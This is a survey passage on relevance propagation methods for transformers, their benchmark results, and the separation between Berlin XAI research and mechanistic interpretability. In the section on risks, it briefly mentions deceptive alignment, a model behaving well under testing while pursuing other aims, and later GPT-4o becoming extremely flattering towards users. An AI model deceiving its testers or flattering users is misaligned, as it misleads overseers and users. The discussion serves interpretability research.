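| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the network on many partly masked copies of the image. Both versions of LRP with the γ-rule outperform it and need far less computation.

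These scores somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers searched for the combination of rules and γ values that did best in this kind of test. They settled on γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and γ = 0.05 for most linear layers. They warn that other models may need different values, so someone with a new image transformer has to repeat the search or risk a less faithful heatmap.

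### What an explanation costs

A method that removes or suppresses one token at a time needs a forward pass for every token, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 passes. LRP takes two or three passes whatever the length of the text, though each pass takes longer when the text is long. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of their tests on language models because it would have needed too much computation.

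LRP's weakness is its memory use. Even if the program recomputes some activations instead of storing them all, the memory it needs for them grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a network with four times as many layers needs about twice as much. The programs in these tests also had to store the full table of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. This ruled out FlashAttention, a faster procedure that never stores the full table. LRP is therefore most likely to run out of memory on long documents, where running one pass per token also takes the most computation.

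### Two ways to compute one product

Leave-one-out scores each token by subtracting the model's output without that token from its output for the full text. This method is slow but easy to interpret. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether LRP could serve as a fast substitute.

You et al. first showed that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out always meets this requirement because it uses only inputs and outputs. Earlier work had shown that LRP can violate the requirement through the arrangement of ReLUs. You et al. found a simpler violation in AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the two factors.

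Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A program can compute this in two ways.

1. If it computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 and 6. The relevances are 6, 6 and 12.
2. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the last multiplication gives 12 to x₁, and x₂ and x₃ share the other 12. The relevances are 12, 6 and 6.

Setting any one of the inputs to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases.

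This violation is harder to defend than the earlier ReLU examples, in which the two networks had different hidden neurons, because the order of a multiplication is only a programming choice. Achtibat and colleagues also derived the rule for products of more than two factors, so one way to avoid the violation is to treat x₁x₂x₃ as a single operation, which would give each input a relevance of 8. For attention, You and colleagues similarly suggest treating larger blocks as one unit when passing relevance back.

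They tested how much the order of multiplication matters in a trained network by building a small classifier of handwritten digits with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Linear attention outputs QKᵀV, and a program can multiply either the first two or the last two matrices first. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their correlations with leave-one-out were only 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmap for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still disagree with interventions.

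In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them. The experiment therefore shows that the rule has a defect, but not how much harm the defect does in standard language models.

### Relevance that bypasses the softmax

A study by You and colleagues then compared both rule sets with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once. They used versions trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences (the SST dataset) and of IMDB reviews. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its score in a removal test that, like Achtibat and colleagues', compares both orders of removal.

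| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but on IMDB there was practically no difference. You et al. suggest that words in long reviews depend on each other more, which would make removing one word at a time less informative.

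They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule for the gap on SST. The rule relies on the slopes of the softmax at the actual scores, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed altogether. But CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, so the comparison can't show which change matters more.

On SST, switching to CP-LRP's treatment in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all 12 did. Switching only the first six raised it to just 0.29. You et al. conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, because switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

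### Why the two results are compatible

CP-LRP can match leave-one-out more closely while AttnLRP does better in removal tests, because the two tests measure different things. In You and colleagues' table, leave-one-out had a lower removal score than either version of LRP on both datasets, so a method that matches leave-one-out more closely won't necessarily have a better removal score.

When words are redundant, an attribution that conserves the total score can still correlate poorly with leave-one-out. Suppose a film review gets 4 points for containing "wonderful" or "superb" (or both), and 1 more for praising the acting. A review with all three clues scores 5. Removing either adjective alone doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out assigns 0, 0 and 1. An attribution of 2, 2 and 1 would conserve the total, but its correlation with leave-one-out is −1, the lowest possible.

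| Order of removal | Scores after each step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, most relevant first | 5, 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| Attribution, least relevant first | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 |
| Leave-one-out, most relevant first | 4, 4, 0 | 2.67 |
| Leave-one-out, least relevant first | 5, 1, 0 | 2.00 |

The removal score is 0.67 for the attribution and −0.67 for leave-one-out. The removal test uses only the order of the tokens, while the correlation depends on the size of the scores, so two attributions that rank the tokens identically can correlate differently with leave-one-out.

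The models also differ, since BERT lacks the gated and routing layers that accounted for much of AttnLRP's lead on LLaMa 2 and Mixtral. Neither method clearly did better in the removal tests on BERT. CP-LRP was ahead on IMDB, and AttnLRP led by only 0.04 on SST. That lead means little, because changing the treatment of one layer can move the SST score by 0.19. Using CP-LRP's treatment in all twelve layers gave 0.79, while using it in every layer except the first gave 0.98.

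### Finding the subject of a verb

In tests of grammar, researchers know more about which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 examples from real text and explained the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Taking the difference cancels out whatever a word adds equally to both logits.

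They included ALTI-Logit, a decomposition method that Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights constant, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted cases in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Random |
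|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 68.8 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| BERT-large | – | 56.0 | 64.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that hold the attention weights constant. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models are built from similar parts. Llama's gated layers might explain AttnLRP's success there. But BERT and GPT-2 have no gated layers, so gating can't explain why AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT and lost to it on GPT-2.

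In You and colleagues' experiment, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on BERT-base than AttnLRP did, but in the other BERT results AttnLRP was better at finding the subject on the same kind of model. Which method does better therefore depends on the task and the measure as well as the model.

An earlier version of this test mislabelled some sentences because it always marked the first subject, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. Marking the right subject raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, using a measure based on the subject's rank. Arras and colleagues also tried a measure under which the subject should have positive relevance and every other word zero or negative relevance. Every decomposition method did worse than random on it, so positive relevance is not confined to the subject.

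### Gains from later refinements

Bakish and colleagues report that adding relevance for word positions improves on AttnLRP, but the gains are uneven. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, their main removal score rose from 0.365 to 0.377, and on next-word prediction from 0.559 to 0.562. A second measure, the error caused by masking tokens, improved more on multiple-choice questions, falling from 66.4 to 61.3. On IMDB reviews with the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, this error fell from 8.07 to 4.92 in one version of the test but rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.08, in another.

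The improvement may come as much from the method's last step, which adds up only the positive relevance, as from the positions themselves. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step for LLaMa 2-7B on IMDB, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The main comparisons don't include the natural control, AttnLRP with only its positive relevance.

The position rule's result also depends on how a program groups a product. With rotary encoding, the attention score depends only on the difference between the two positions, so a program could rotate only the query by that difference and get the same score. Under Bakish and colleagues' equal split, positions would receive half of the score's relevance if the program rotates both the query and the key, but a quarter if it rotates only the query.

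On image transformers, positional relevance improved scores by an average of about 4 points out of 100 in the test that removes the least relevant pixels first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Its heatmaps also covered the photographed objects slightly better, which makes them easier to read. But a faithful heatmap doesn't need to cover the whole object if the network uses only part of it.

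DynamicLRP attaches rules to elementary operations and was meant to make LRP more widely applicable rather than more accurate. Lee and Millan Arias report a removal score of 1.77 on the image network VGG, compared with 1.69 for a specialized program, and found that the two performed equally on an image transformer. On SQuAD v2, the token that DynamicLRP rated most relevant was part of the answer in 93.7 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5-large. These results suggest that a general program loses little or nothing in quality, at least on models with up to about a billion parameters.

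### Choosing rules for a task

AttnLRP has the best support for scoring the input words of Llama-type models, because it did well both in removal tests and in finding the subject of a verb. For GPT-2, the grammar results support ALTI-Logit or CP-LRP. If the text is short enough, it is better to directly measure the effect of removing a single word, because even CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 is too low to replace that measurement.

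For image transformers, CP-LRP with a well-chosen γ is a reasonable default. AttnLRP's small advantage may not justify also passing relevance through the softmax.

Tests on input words are weak evidence that a method assigns the right relevance to attention heads and neurons inside the model. A method can rank words well while getting these components wrong, because errors can cancel as relevance propagates back to the input. Checking whether AttnLRP gives queries and keys the right relevance, for example, requires intervening on them directly, with techniques such as activation patching.

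There is also little evidence on how well the rules work for the way people now use language models. The SQuAD passages had at most 4,060 tokens, and the explained outputs were single words, short answers or class labels. When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, much of the relevance for the final answer may fall on text that the model wrote itself. To trace that relevance back to the user's question, researchers would have to explain those intermediate words too, and errors could accumulate from one explanation to the next.

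## Why did this research stay apart from safety-motivated interpretability?

LRP was almost five years old when researchers began using the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The first article aimed to explain neurons by their weights. Members of the team later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021 and compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

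Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying language models from the inside. They had published analyses of how neural networks handle grammar since 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from NLP, describe how these specialists and the mechanistic community came to work in parallel with little contact. Their account is good evidence about the mechanistic side, but it hardly discusses the Berlin school, so applying it to LRP takes some inference.

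### What recent overviews cite

One rough measure of the distance between the two fields is whether overviews of mechanistic interpretability mention LRP. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and safety organizations, lists several methods for explaining single decisions, including integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not LRP. The preprint's bibliography has no paper with Bach, Lapuschkin, Montavon or Samek as first author. It does include a Berlin paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, which shows that someone can alter a picture to produce almost any heatmap.

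In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite the 2015 LRP paper in their history of the field as one of several works on feature attribution. They also list older work that they would now count as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, including Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 study of image networks. That study introduced the deconvolution method, which the Berlin group compared with LRP in its early tests. Both methods run backward through the layers of a trained network, but LRP is not on their mechanistic list.

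Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite the 2015 paper as an example of a saliency method, which highlights the important parts of an input. Their list of early NLP analyses includes the 2017 translation study by Ding and colleagues, which was the first to apply LRP to attention. So when NLP researchers complained that newcomers had overlooked their literature, the overlooked work included some that used LRP.

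There is less evidence from Berlin. Samek and colleagues' large review came out in 2020, too early to cover much work on circuits. By 2025, contact between the two fields is clear. The paper on SemanticLens has "mechanistic understanding" in its title, and PRISM tested descriptions of neurons that OpenAI had labelled, as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

These texts are a small, hand-picked sample, and a missing citation doesn't prove that the authors had never heard of LRP. They are consistent with two groups of researchers who knew of each other's work but rarely built on it before about 2023.

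### The same repair, developed twice

The two fields sometimes had similar aims, as their work on spurious cues shows. In Berlin, SpRAy sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can spot a suspicious strategy in the model's behavior, and ClArC then makes the trained model less sensitive to the cue behind it. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT for much the same purpose while studying circuits in language models.

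The test case for SHIFT, a four-step method, was a classifier that used short biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the language model's activations down into features.
2. A gradient-based estimate ranks the features by their effect on the classifier's output.
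3. A person reads texts that activate the most influential features and marks the features that concern gender.
4. The program sets the marked features to zero. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

On test biographies of men and women in both professions, the original classifier mostly followed gender. After the change it mostly followed profession.

| | SpRAy and ClArC | SHIFT |
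|---|---|---|
| What a person inspects | Groups of similar heatmaps | Individual features |
| What the person has to recognize | What the highlighted parts of the images have in common | What the texts that activate a feature have in common |
| How the cue is removed | By shifting, projecting or penalizing along a vector | By setting features to zero |
| What has to exist first | Images with and without the cue | A trained sparse autoencoder |

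Both procedures need a person to tell legitimate cues from spurious ones, and both can damage the model if the direction they remove also carries useful information. The main practical difference is that ClArC needs examples of the cue, which SpRAy can help find, whereas SHIFT needs an autoencoder that happens to represent the cue as a separate feature. Researchers tested ClArC on photographs and SHIFT on biographies, so the results can't be compared directly. The resemblance is evidence of a shared aim, but it doesn't show that either group borrowed from the other.

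### A name chosen to exclude saliency methods

The best-documented cause of the separation is the name "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed several times that he coined it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. Those methods dominated interpretability research on images in 2020, when computer vision was the dominant field in machine learning. That year, more than three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any NLP conference.

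Saphra and Wiegreffe call the saliency methods of that time gradient-based and count LRP among them. This is partly fair, because LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases. But the other rules depart from the gradient, and all of them assign relevance to hidden neurons before assigning it to pixels. Researchers who knew LRP only from its heatmaps could easily have missed that it can also rank the parts of a network.

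The name explains how the boundary arose better than it explains why the boundary lasted. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that "mechanistic" has since acquired:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between its input and its output
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research from the mechanistic community
- all research on interpretability, especially of language models

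Concept relevance propagation, which ranks hidden channels by their relevance, fits the second meaning. The ice-bear experiment with AttnLRP comes close to the first, because the researchers changed individual neurons and observed how the output changed. Only the third meaning clearly excludes the Berlin group's work, because of who the researchers are.

Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, relied on something like this third meaning in a popular guide from 2022. He gave no strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he classified activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique, although that paper used it to edit a model. An outside group would find it hard to cross such a boundary by changing its methods.

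### Distrust of heatmaps

Growing doubts about heatmaps were part of the background to the new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020, which is good evidence that these doubts helped turn people away from saliency methods. The claim that they turned people away from LRP in particular is an inference, since critics often tested other methods.

The two communities also shared some of the doubts. Some of the most damaging evidence, including the manipulated heatmaps, came from Berlin researchers, and Binder and colleagues agreed with their critics that an explanation should change when a network's weights do.

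Mechanistic tools have faced similar criticism. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. This resembles the complaint that some heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many of the old criticisms, including a lack of causal evidence, also apply to probes and sparse autoencoders in current mechanistic work.

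Doubts of this kind also apply to much of mechanistic interpretability, but its researchers kept working on the problems instead of abandoning their methods. By 2023, some of them had taken up gradient-based attribution again as one tool among others. The doubts are a reason to demand better tests, but they don't explain why the mechanistic community returned to gradients before it tried LRP.

### Explaining a decision or explaining an algorithm

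Sharkey and colleagues offer a more substantial reason. They describe local attribution methods as explaining why a model made a particular decision, while they define mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems.

Induction heads in language models illustrate the difference. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the letter after it. An LRP heatmap of this prediction would divide the logit of "B" among the five letters. It might give most of the relevance to an earlier "B", which would be correct and useful, but it wouldn't show that the same heads would continue "XYX" with "Y". A reader could predict this from the explanation of how the heads work, because the procedure applies to any pair of letters.

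The mechanistic account is incomplete too. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the whole path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would not meet that standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that induction heads would not, because one would still have to explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it turns the attended letter into a prediction.

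Philosophers have criticised XAI on similar grounds. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe XAI as a "divide-and-conquer strategy" that develops many methods and matches each to a particular user and purpose. They argue that these methods, even taken together, don't explain how a system works as a whole. They recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into functional parts, locating those parts and experimenting on them. They accept that this takes more time and labour.

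In one of their examples, CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as relevant would show that CLIP had used it, but not why CLIP prefers the label to the fruit. Researchers found an answer in neurons inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

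Kauffmann and colleagues in Berlin later found the same weakness in a different way, when they showed that CLIP relied on a logo to compare garbage trucks. The mechanistic study gives more detail about which internal parts are responsible, while Kauffmann and colleagues measured how much relying on one such cue reduced performance in a practical task. Both findings would be useful to someone who wanted to deploy CLIP.

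The well-documented difference between the two fields' questions is one of degree. Kästner and Crook cite the Clever Hans study by Lapuschkin and colleagues as one of the tools that explain "narrow aspects" of AI systems. That description fits a single heatmap better than it fits the whole study, in which the researchers grouped heatmaps from an entire dataset, formed a hypothesis about the classifier's strategy, and tested it by pasting a copyright tag into new pictures. This is close to the systematic experimentation that Kästner and Crook recommend, although the study didn't identify the parts of the classifier that carried out the strategy.

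### Which risks each side had in mind

Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they often joined because of arguments that language models threaten human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Barez and colleagues, for example, doubt that training on human feedback and searching for harmful answers will catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. If behaviour can mislead in this way, researchers have a reason to study the computation behind it.

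The Berlin group usually gave other reasons for its work, such as checking classifiers and complying with the law, and its applications came largely from medicine and the natural sciences. Both groups' motives are documented, but it is an inference that the difference in motives kept them apart. The inference is reasonable, because people who worry about uncontrollable AI tend to read different papers and test different models from people who worry about misdiagnosed tumours.

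The two fields had more in common than this suggests. A Clever Hans classifier and a deceptive model both give the right answer for a reason that testers would reject if they knew it. The classifier isn't trying to deceive anyone, and its cue is usually simple, so the cue may be much easier to find. Lapuschkin and colleagues still linked their examples to AI safety as early as 2019. Kästner and Crook make the connection through law, citing the EU AI Act's requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems understand what those systems can and can't do as a reason for mechanistic research.

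Saphra and Wiegreffe name social responsibility, curiosity and better tools as the motives that the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities share. They associate concern about catastrophic risk with the many mechanistic researchers who also belong to the alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A recent survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), overstates the common ground when it cites them for the claim that the two communities shared the goal of AI safety.

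### Different places to publish, learn and find money

Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and rarely published in academic venues. Some members of the alignment community argued against publication because they feared that a better understanding of AI would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

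Judging by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches, little mechanistic interpretability research reached academic databases. In Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, they found 960 works from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning", but 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They found only isolated examples of the latter from before 2023. They acknowledge that the comparison exaggerates the difference in activity, because the index leaves out forum posts and the search misses papers that don't use the term. But a researcher who relied on such an index would have missed most of the field.

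The Berlin group published in journals such as *PLOS ONE*, *Pattern Recognition* and *Information Fusion*, which the forums were unlikely to discuss. Beginners in mechanistic interpretability also had little reason to read older work. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides, including Nanda's, often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. By then LRP was at least six years old, and in 2019 Voita and colleagues had used it to rank attention heads.

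People also entered the two fields by different routes. Since 2021, the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) has brought many people without a background in machine learning into mechanistic interpretability. At some elite universities, student societies discussed the subject and existential risk over meals. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. In Berlin, researchers usually came through a university or Fraunhofer, with German and European public funding.

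All of this is documented for the mechanistic side, but no source consulted here shows that a forum, grant or training programme kept any individual researcher from reading about LRP. Still, separate institutions probably explain why the separation lasted so long better than any technical objection does. They would have had the same effect even if everyone had thought highly of heatmaps, and they also kept the mechanistic community apart from NLP researchers whose methods were much closer to its own.

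### Late rules for transformers, and the patent

LRP was also slow to become convenient for language models. The mechanistic community turned to transformers in 2021, when the available LRP rules for attention still had serious flaws. Ali and colleagues published CP-LRP in 2022, a complete implementation for transformers followed in 2023, and AttnLRP appeared only in 2024. Gradients, by contrast, worked on every model from the start and came with the standard software.

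Mechanistic researchers began to look for a faster substitute for activation patching in those years. Patching replaces one component's activation at a time and runs the model again, which takes too long for a large model with many components. The fast estimates they adopted in 2023 used ordinary gradients. To use LRP instead, they would have had to choose between incomplete rules and perhaps write new ones for the model at hand.

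This explanation is inferred from the dates. It accounts well for 2021 to 2023, but not for the earlier period, when the Circuits researchers studied the kind of image network for which LRP's rules and software were most mature.

The patent is a weaker explanation. Companies might hesitate to build a patented method into a product, and several leading mechanistic interpretability researchers work for companies. But no source found so far links the patent or the licence terms to LRP's low uptake. A patent also doesn't stop anyone citing a method in a review or teaching it to beginners, and LXT's developers expressly allow scientific use.

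### Complaints from both sides

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers objected publicly that the mechanistic work was reinventing existing methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject. He also invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP conferences and workshops. Few did, partly because the main NLP association then restricted preprints, a policy it has since changed.

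Stephen Casper of MIT made a similar criticism from within the safety community. In a series of forum posts in 2023, he argued that safety-motivated interpretability had become isolated and kept renaming problems that other fields already knew about. He wasn't defending heatmaps, and in a paper he led that year on planted triggers, he and his coauthors noted how poorly heatmaps had done in earlier tests. One can think the mechanistic community was too insular and still doubt that LRP was what it lacked.

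Some mechanistic researchers found little they could use in academic interpretability. Reverse-engineering a network often produces a description of one model, which is hard to turn into a benchmark score and therefore hard to publish. These researchers also saw limited value in judging an explanation by how helpful people find it. That objection applies to only part of the Berlin group's work. The group ran user studies, but its main tests delete pixels or words and measure how the model responds.

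Within XAI, Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek published a position paper in 2024 that accepts some of the criticism. They distinguish explanations that serve people affected by a model, such as by justifying a decision, from explanations that help researchers question the model and find its faults. They argue that XAI has neglected the second kind and that safe AI depends on it. Samek's own group had been doing such work since its study of the horse photographs, so the paper partly defends what the group was already doing. It also brings XAI's stated purpose much closer to that of the mechanistic community.

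Not everyone thinks a closer tie to safety would help. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) hopes that interpretability will eventually make AI safer but sees no clear success so far. He discusses how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits. Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and to favour methods that lead from analysis to a better model. ClArC and SHIFT were both designed to do that, and people can use them whether they worry more about missed melanomas or deceptive AI.

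## What have relevance propagation and circuit analysis shared since 2023?

In *RelP* (2025), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle of TU Berlin, with Ashkan Khakzar and Neel Nanda, combined LRP with a standard technique of circuit analysis. Their method, relevance patching, estimates which components of a language model affect an answer. Its formula differs by one term from one that circuit researchers already used.

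### Activation patching and a faster estimate

Activation patching uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one prompt might be "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which a competent model continues with "Ann". The other prompt swaps the names, so the right continuation becomes "Tom". Researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation on the second. If this makes "Tom" more likely, that component helps to determine who receives the book.

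Let L be the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Tom", n the component's activation on the original prompt, and n′ its activation on the other one. The component's effect is

L(original prompt with n replaced by n′) − L(original prompt)

averaged over many pairs of prompts. This measures what the component does, but each component needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 attention heads, so testing the heads alone takes 1,024 runs per pair.

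Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster estimate:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

The slope ∂L/∂n is the gradient on the original prompt. One forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that this estimate was better at finding circuits than an earlier program based on activation patching.

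### Where the slopes mislead

The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly as n moves to n′. According to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Nanda had already noticed that the estimate is inaccurate in the residual stream, the list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. The activations there are large, and the normalization layers applied to them are far from linear.

Suppose the residual stream holds the numbers 7 and 1 on one prompt and 1 and 7 on the other, and L is the first number after RMSNorm. The denominator is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5 on both prompts, so L falls from 7/5 = 1.4 to 1/5 = 0.2, and the true effect of patching is −1.2.

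The slopes at the original numbers are only 0.004 and −0.028, because a small rise in the 7 also raises the denominator, which cancels most of the rise. Attribution patching therefore gives −6 × 0.004 + 6 × (−0.028) = −0.19, less than a sixth of the true effect.

Relevance patching replaces the slope with c, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · c

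With the CP-LRP rule for normalization, the denominator stays at 5. The factors are then 0.2 and 0, and the estimate is −6 × 0.2 = −1.2, which is exactly right.

Relevance patching is right here because both prompts give the same denominator. If the patched numbers were 1 and 1, the denominator would drop to 1 and L would be 1, so the true effect would be −0.4. Relevance patching would still give −1.2, and attribution patching would give −0.02. Swapping two names probably changes the overall size of the activations very little, so this kind of test suits relevance patching.

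### Tests on eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts, like the one about the book. They computed the effects by activation patching and measured how well each fast estimate correlated with these effects. The table gives the correlations to two decimal places, with attribution patching first in each cell and relevance patching second.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
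|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
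| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The paper's abstract highlights the largest gain, for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Most gains for attention outputs were small because attribution patching already did well there.

The weakest results for relevance patching came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model. One model doesn't establish a trend, but this result is a reason for caution about the much larger models that companies deploy. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated effects are the right size, since it would be perfect even if every estimate were three times too large. Such an error matters little for ranking components, but it matters for predicting how far the answer shifts when one of them changes.

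Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass. Unlike attribution patching, the relevance-based method requires someone to choose rules for each type of model. The tasks were also simple, with ready-made pairs of prompts and one-token answers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave longer generated text, and cases where nobody can supply a second prompt, to future work.

### Which rules did the work?

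The experiments used only a few LRP rules. The researchers treated the denominators of normalization layers as constants, as in CP-LRP, and did the same with the part of each activation function that scales its input, as in MambaLRP. For the gated layers in Qwen2 and Gemma2, they split relevance equally between the two factors. They used LRP-0 for all linear layers.

The paper lists CP-LRP's attention rule as an option, but the researchers didn't apply it. They passed relevance through the attention heads with ordinary gradients, and Ali and colleagues had shown that these don't conserve relevance. Conservation throughout the network therefore can't explain the high correlations. The frozen denominators and activation functions are the more likely cause, though the published comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

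Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a better choice of rules might improve the results for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights is one candidate, but it would hide any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

### Features and neurons as parts of a circuit

A circuit can consist of whole attention heads and layers, but these usually do many jobs at once. Researchers therefore often build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This extra network turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of features,

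f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

of which only a few are active at a time, and then tries to rebuild x from them. W, b₁ and b₂ are learned. Whatever the features fail to rebuild becomes an error term, which researchers can include in the circuit as another part.

To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average activations and compare the result with two extremes, the whole model and a model in which everything is averaged:

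faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(all averaged)) / (L(whole model) − L(all averaged))

If the whole model scores 5, the averaged model 1 and the circuit 4, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Applying the same formula to the model without the circuit gives a measure called completeness, which should be close to zero because the rest of the model can't do the task if the circuit is complete.

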